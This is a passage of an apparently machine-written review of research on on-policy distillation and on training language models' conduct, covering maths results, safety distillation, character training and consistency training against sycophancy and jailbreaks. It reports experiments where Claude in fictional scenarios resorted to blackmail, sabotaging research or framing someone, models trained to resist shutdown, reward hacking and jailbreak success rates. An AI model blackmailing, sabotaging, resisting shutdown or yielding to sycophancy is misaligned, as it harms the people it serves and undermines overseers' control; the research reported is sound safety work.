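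Experiments with repeated sampling fit this. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems using several teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The distilled students did better than the base model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the base model had caught up by 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). They conclude that on-policy distillation makes answers the base model could already reach more likely and adds no new ones.

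With that many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, a US school mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Cui and colleagues therefore checked solutions by hand. They sampled 256 answers to each problem from three years of the AIME, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after distillation. When only the distilled student had solved a problem, they drew 768 more answers from the undistilled student.

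After this check, no problem remained that only a distilled student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems, and its two distilled versions solved 65 and 63 of them. Distillation did make the student far more reliable. It raised the success rate on about 90% of the problems the student could already solve when one teacher was used, and on 84% when the other was. However, both teachers were made by training this same student with reinforcement learning, so they may have had few new abilities to pass on.

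### When the strongest teacher is not the best

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without extra reinforcement learning on maths. The 4B model with reinforcement learning was the strongest of the four, but they describe it as the least effective teacher, and its student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. The 1.7B model with the same kind of training was the best teacher.

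The failure is much smaller in the paper's table of final results. The 4B teacher's student scored 9.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 10.6% for the 1.7B teacher's student. Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, the two students scored 26.7 and 28.1, and reinforcement learning without a teacher gave 22.4. The stronger teacher was no better than the weaker one, but it was better than having no teacher. When the student was the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through post-training, the 4B teacher did better on three of four benchmarks, but the difference was clear only on AIME 2025 (37.5% compared with 32.5%).

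To explain why a strong teacher can fail, Wang, Wang and colleagues define informativeness as the average log-ratio per token in the student's correct answers minus the average in its wrong ones. If correct answers average −0.3 and wrong ones −0.5, informativeness is +0.2, and the teacher scores correct answers higher on average. Informativeness was negative throughout training with the strongest teacher. It started negative with the best teacher and later rose above zero, and it stayed near zero with the two teachers without reinforcement learning.

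A teacher whose scores favour correct answers can still fail to improve the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers: JustRL-1.5B, which several of the same researchers had earlier made from this student by reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own series. The 7B teacher was slightly better at maths but didn't improve the student, while JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Yet the two teachers' scores separated correct from wrong answers about equally well, with a randomly chosen correct answer outscoring a wrong one 75% of the time for the 7B teacher and 73% for JustRL-1.5B.

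### Length exploitation

The teacher's scores can also reward answers for their length. Wang, Wang and colleagues average the log-ratio over all tokens in an answer, so the student can raise its score in two ways without reasoning better. It can pad a wrong answer. If the answer's 200 tokens average −0.5, adding 1,800 filler tokens to which both models assign the same high probability brings the average to −0.05. The student can also write a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and stop before the difficult reasoning. In their experiments, some students' answers grew to the length limit and others shrank to almost nothing. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell.

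They tested two remedies that limit extreme log-ratios. Clipping sets every value beyond a fixed bound to that bound, and log-scaling replaces each value a with sign(a)·log(1 + |a|). Log-scaling would turn the −3.91 for "124" into −1.59. With the 1.7B teacher, log-scaling raised the student's average from 28.1 to 30.4. With the 4B teacher, log-scaling made almost no difference, but clipping raised the average from 26.7 to 28.1.

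Cui and colleagues studied a more severe collapse, in which ordinary Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher's own answers almost never had either fault. The cause was already visible before training, when the untrained student's answers with the highest average teacher scores were unusually long and repetitive. One likely reason the teacher scores repetitive text highly, despite rarely producing it, is that repetition is easy to predict once it has begun, so both models give it similar probabilities and the log-ratio stays near zero.

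Leaving truncated answers out of the loss raised average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT on the teacher's answers gave 16.4%. Li, Zuo and colleagues also recommend this SFT when the teacher and student reason differently, but it trains the student on teacher-written text, which on-policy distillation was supposed to avoid.

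### Teachers that got the training problems wrong

If the teacher mainly passed on solutions, it should teach best on problems it can solve. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested this with two students, each paired with two teachers, one ordinary and one improved by reinforcement learning. For each student, they collected 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the change in the student's average score on six maths benchmarks.

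| Student | Teacher | Teachers failed | Teachers succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Whether the teachers had solved the problems made little difference. Each teacher had only one attempt per problem, so one that "failed" might have solved it on another try. Even so, the successful teachers must have taught something more general than particular answers.

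Part of what the student learns seems to be when to be uncertain. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It tends to be high where a line of reasoning could branch and low where the next step is obvious. Yang, Tang and colleagues built an artificial teacher that ranked tokens exactly as the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, did. They then adjusted the teacher's temperature at every position until its entropy matched that of JustRL-1.5B. The student gained 2.2 points from this teacher, compared with 4.8 from JustRL-1.5B itself. Much of the benefit can therefore come from reweighting options the student already has, which fits the results with many attempts.

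### Problems the student never solves

Chen, Shao and colleagues train the student only on problems that the teacher solves more often. They sampled eight answers to each training problem from an 8B teacher and from each student. On 23% of all the problems, the teacher succeeded at least once and the 0.6B student never did. On another 54%, the student succeeded, but less often than the teacher. The method applies forward KL to the first group, where the student needs tokens it rarely picks, and reverse KL to the second. It trains on only selected tokens in each answer.

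With students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method averaged 28.9, 40.5 and 54.3 on eight benchmarks. Ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 27.0, 39.0 and 52.3, and reinforcement learning without a teacher averaged 26.0, 39.5 and 51.6. On test problems that the students had failed in all eight attempts before training, students of all three sizes were more likely to succeed at least once after training with forward KL than with reverse KL. These successes needn't reflect new skills, since a student can easily fail eight times at a problem it sometimes solves.

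A stronger teacher clearly helped in this study. Ordinary distillation from the same 8B model before its reinforcement learning gave only 19.6, 29.2 and 36.1. Even the 0.6B student gained from the improved teacher, so a large difference in size or ability between teacher and student doesn't by itself make the teacher ineffective.

*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to three teachers, which specialize in maths, programming and following instructions. The method reduces a teacher's influence as the student's test results approach the teacher's, and increases it if the student gets worse. The student averaged 32.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for ordinary distillation from the three teachers. Much of this small gain may come from starting with a merger of the three teachers, because the method reached only 31.5 from an ordinary SFT checkpoint.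 More usefully, the paper found that the student's token probabilities still differed from the teachers' long after its estimated ability had caught up. Ordinary distillation would keep correcting these differences even when the student had nothing left to learn from the teacher.

### A mismatch in the other direction

On-policy distillation solves one part of the problem of a too-strong teacher, because the student no longer has to learn from long answers in unfamiliar wording. But the teacher now has to judge text that is unfamiliar to it. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured the effect of this by having a teacher take over the student's answers partway through. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at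 10,000 or more. The instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

A stronger teacher can undo what a student has learned. When Li, Zuo and colleagues trained JustRL-1.5B with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, although the teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The result was almost the same when the teacher was the much weaker 1.5B model that JustRL was made from. The loss pulls the student towards the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not it is better.

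A teacher can also be too similar to the student, because a student learns nothing from a teacher whose predictions all match its own. In ten pairings of student and teacher, Yang, Tang and colleagues found that students gained most from teachers whose entropy rose and fell at different places from their own. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma and proposes using the teacher's scores only to decide which tokens get credit in successful answers. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and a Qwen3-8B teacher from another family, this method averaged 40.0 on maths benchmarks, 4.7 points more than ordinary on-policy distillation.

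Missing knowledge also remains a problem. If a teacher knows a birth year that the student doesn't, it will assign low probability to "I'm not sure", and training could still push the student to guess. Giving the teacher extra information may make this worse. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave teachers hints that the students couldn't see. The students improved faster at first but later got worse, because part of the teacher's advantage came from the hints rather than from a skill the students could learn.

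### Tests on safety

Most of these experiments concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about alignment. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned about safety throughout pre-training, and its safety survived later fine-tuning unusually well. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was a standard model of the same size. The table gives average attack success rates on four benchmarks before and after one round of fine-tuning on harmless maths problems.

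| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (the teacher), after safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student trained on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student's own text, scored by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student's own text, scored by an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Both ways of learning from SafeLM made the student safe at first, but it stayed safe only when SafeLM scored the student's own text. The choice of text may not fully explain this difference, because the run on SafeLM's text used forward KL and the run on the student's text used reverse KL. The student also kept its general abilities, averaging 48% on four ordinary benchmarks, compared with the teacher's 27%.

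The method also worked with larger students from another family. After the maths fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for the version given ordinary safety training. But once 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 student did no better than the one with ordinary safety training. All these results come from a single safety teacher, which was weaker than its students in everything but safety, so they don't show what a much stronger teacher would do.

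A model can also act as its own safety teacher if developers show the teacher copy rules that they withhold from the student copy. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does this with a written safety policy and describes on-policy distillation for safety as underexplored. *EOPSA* (2026) reports two weaknesses of the approach. The added instructions change the teacher's style, so irrelevant corrections dilute the safety signal. Also, once the student has begun an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance breaks down towards the end of that answer.

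## Training character and consistency on a teacher's answers or the model's own

Most of the experiments so far measured skill, such as solving maths problems. Developers also train conduct, such as when a model refuses, whether it admits ignorance, and whether it sticks to a right answer when a user objects. A model that can't solve an equation has to learn how to solve it, but nearly every instruction-tuned model can already write a refusal or "I'm not sure" and only has to learn when to do so.

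One way to check whether a behaviour is within a model's ability is to ask for it in the prompt. If the model complies, training only has to make it behave that way without the request. Refusal seems to need very little training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse effectively. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which short template refusals restored refusal behaviour but substantially weakened reasoning. Any model could write such a template, so the harm to reasoning can't come from text that was too hard for the model. Xie and colleagues suspect that safety data from outside sources harms reasoning because it differs from what the model itself would write.

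Some conduct takes skill, however. A model has to recognize a disguised harmful request before it can refuse it, and it has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't before it can admit ignorance at the right moments.

### A teacher writing in character

Character training aims to give a model traits, such as curiosity or thoughtfulness, that appear in every kind of conversation. Anthropic first used it for Claude 3. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately harmful one. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and its answers became the chosen responses. The rejected responses were answers to the same prompts, without the constitution, from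 the smaller models being trained (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

After DPO, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, all in its new character. The final training step was SFT on these texts.

Knowing which model wrote each response is enough to tell which one is chosen. The same was true in safety training with GPT-4o's answers, which left the attack success rate high. This should do less harm here, because only the teacher wrote in character and the pairs are meant mostly to teach a difference in manner. The loss also included a small term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses.

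To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the 11 characters, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. Models given a character only through a system prompt (instructions at the start of a conversation) often lost it. The trained models kept it more reliably, and more so after the second stage than after DPO alone. The teacher's general habits can't explain this, because the same teacher played all 11 characters, so those habits wouldn't help the classifier tell them apart.

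In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model gave the second when the user asked to hear more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for the second answer. The last column shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of the model trained with DPO only.

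| Student | DPO only | DPO and self-written texts | Judged more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 88% |

The second stage clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. It added training as well as new content, and practice with ten-turn conversations would help in a test of a second turn. Maiya and colleagues did not train a student on reflections written by the teacher, so the experiment can't show that writing its own reflections helped the student.

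Each model also chose between two traits and acted one out without naming it, while a judge guessed which it had chosen. The three students' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. After training, the students chose traits opposed to the constitution less often, even though it described only the desired ones, so they had learned more than a list of phrases.

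The paper reports notable losses on general benchmarks only for the harmful character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points with each of the two benign characters tested.

### The same conduct in the teacher's words and the student's

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) directly compared training on answers rewritten by a teacher, GPT-4.1, with training on answers rewritten by the student, Qwen3.5-4B. They used SFT to teach the student concern for animal welfare and resistance to being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote it to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit.

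Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites gave the student stronger traits but lowered its GPQA score more than training on its own rewrites did. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, but those by Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model from the student's family, preserved it about as well as the student's own. The loss of ability therefore seems to depend on how much the text differs from what the student would write, not on how strong the model that wrote it is. The traits may have been stronger simply because GPT-4.1 argued more forcefully.

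Lee and colleagues found a similar drawback in their work on refusals. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on its own refusals gave a better ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain than training it on refusals from an 8B teacher in the same series. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio was negative whether the student or a larger teacher wrote the data.

Developers can combine a teacher's answers with the model's own. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers, which expressed a philosophy of impermanence, the model's GPQA score fell. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the loss and kept the new behaviour. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not recover the loss.

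It is still common in safety training to use responses written by a stronger model. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the original method trained the model on its own reasoning, while several later groups used reasoning from a different model. In the paper's tests of possible teacher models, larger ones were safer.

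The student can also be its own teacher when training character. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources, on the theory that people could pay a cautious AI less for its cooperation. Such a model should choose a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The student answered open-ended questions about risky decisions, and a frozen copy of it with the constitution in its prompt scored each token of the answers, as in on-policy distillation.

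All four models tested, two Gemma and two Qwen, behaved as intended when the constitution was in the prompt. After distillation, the Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less on average. So training can fail to instil behaviour that a model readily shows when prompted, even when the model never has to imitate another model's text.

### Self-revision

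The practice of having a model improve its own answers dates back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model criticized its answers against a short list of principles, rewrote them, and was then trained on the revisions with SFT. People supplied the principles but did not label any answers as harmful. One aim was to have the model explain its objections instead of giving evasive answers. This method can't add knowledge or skill that the model lacks, as revision by a stronger model can, but training conduct may not require adding any.

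In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions about honesty and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. These answers discussed ethics more openly, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

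A dataset about a tenth as large worked even better, although it looked quite different from the test. Its users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. Claude answered, reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, and rewrote the answer. Training on the rewritten answers gave a rate of about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting.

Claude Sonnet 4 produced this dataset itself, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test a stronger model's answers, which might have worked as well or better.

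They conclude that a model should learn the reasons for good conduct along with examples of it. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy partly supports this. Qwen3-4B learned to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, but did so for only 10% of questions on other subjects. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, the rate rose to 95%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 63%, so the sentence's content explains only part of the effect.

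### Consistency training and stale targets

A model may behave well when asked plainly but badly when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess or a role-play that disguises a harmful request. Consistency training teaches the model to answer the manipulated prompt as it answers the clean one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to each clean prompt and used SFT to train it to give the same answer to the manipulated version. They compared training on these fresh answers with training on stale ones, written by an older model.

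For sycophancy, the stale targets came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the table, "resisted" is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model did not choose a wrong answer suggested by the user. The DPO runs used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen response and its answer to the manipulated prompt as the rejected one.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resisted | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
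|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| SFT, model's own targets | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| SFT, GPT-3.5-Turbo's targets | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO, model's own answers | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

Training on the stale targets made Gemini more sycophantic and lowered its MMLU score by 24 points. Gemini may have copied GPT-3.5-Turbo's weaker way of working through a question, since it is unlikely to have forgotten that much. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less capable and came from another developer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of poor content from those of unfamiliar wording.

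DPO also made Gemini more sycophantic, even though Gemini had written both responses in each pair. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many pairs may have contrasted two equally good answers. Such pairs would resemble the pairs of refusals that made models less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but fulfilled when they were disguised, so refusing was within its ability in every example. This time the stale targets came from the previous generation of the same model family. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that each model fulfilled on one benchmark, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered on another.

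| Student | Targets | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No training | 88.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own | 33.7 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2's | 3.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No training | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Own | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2's | 6.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own | 2.9 | 73.1 |
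| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash's | 11.2 | 87.5 |

The older model's refusals worked about as well as the student's own. They made the Gemma models safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, and had the opposite effect on Gemini. Training on the older model's responses lowered MMLU scores by only 0.5 to 1.6 points in comparison. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older models were not outdated enough to do damage. Familiar wording within a model family may also have helped, as it did with Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites.

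Training on a model's own answers can also do damage if those answers stay fixed during training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT on such answers with a version of on-policy distillation, in which the student answers the manipulated prompt and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with the new method. SFT against sycophancy also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by between 15 and 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. The two methods differed in their loss function as well as the source of the text, so fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement.

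Both methods need a prompt that the model already answers well. If its ordinary behaviour is bad, consistency training can spread that behaviour to other prompts. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven methods on 108 models that had learned various bad behaviours. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse.

### Shallow imitation and lasting change

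A model that has only copied a style can still do well on a test that resembles its training, so one way to detect this is to change the form of the test. Dhoot and colleagues replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or had the model act through a software tool instead of picking an option. The best character-trained Qwen students made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original question format. But with Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better.

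An attacker that adapts to the model is a harder test than a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave no harmful answers on a fixed set after either kind of consistency training. When they trained a separate attacker against each version, it succeeded on about 12% of new harmful requests against the SFT version and on none against the other version.

A model's behavior may also depend on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the fictional situation was not called Claude. Even after training on its constitution, Claude answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. Comparing the two sets of answers would help show whether a model has adopted a character or only learned to describe one.

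Researchers can test whether trained behaviour lasts by training the model further on unrelated, harmless data. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two published versions of Qwen3-32B this way, both of which had learned the philosophy of impermanence. The version trained only on example answers lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the other, which had first trained on documents about the philosophy, lost at most 39%. Each result comes from a single run. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but this was an easier test because the reinforcement learning itself targeted harmlessness.

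Maiya and colleagues did not put their characters through further training, so we don't know how long the characters would last. The best comparison of teacher-written and student-written text on this point is still Shang and colleagues' experiment, in which safety lasted better when the teacher scored the student's own text.

Tests should also cover traits that nobody meant to change. After training in caution, all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. *Side Effects of Character Training* measured character-trained models against one another's constitutions and found that most had taken on the intended values but also showed unintended drift in other values.
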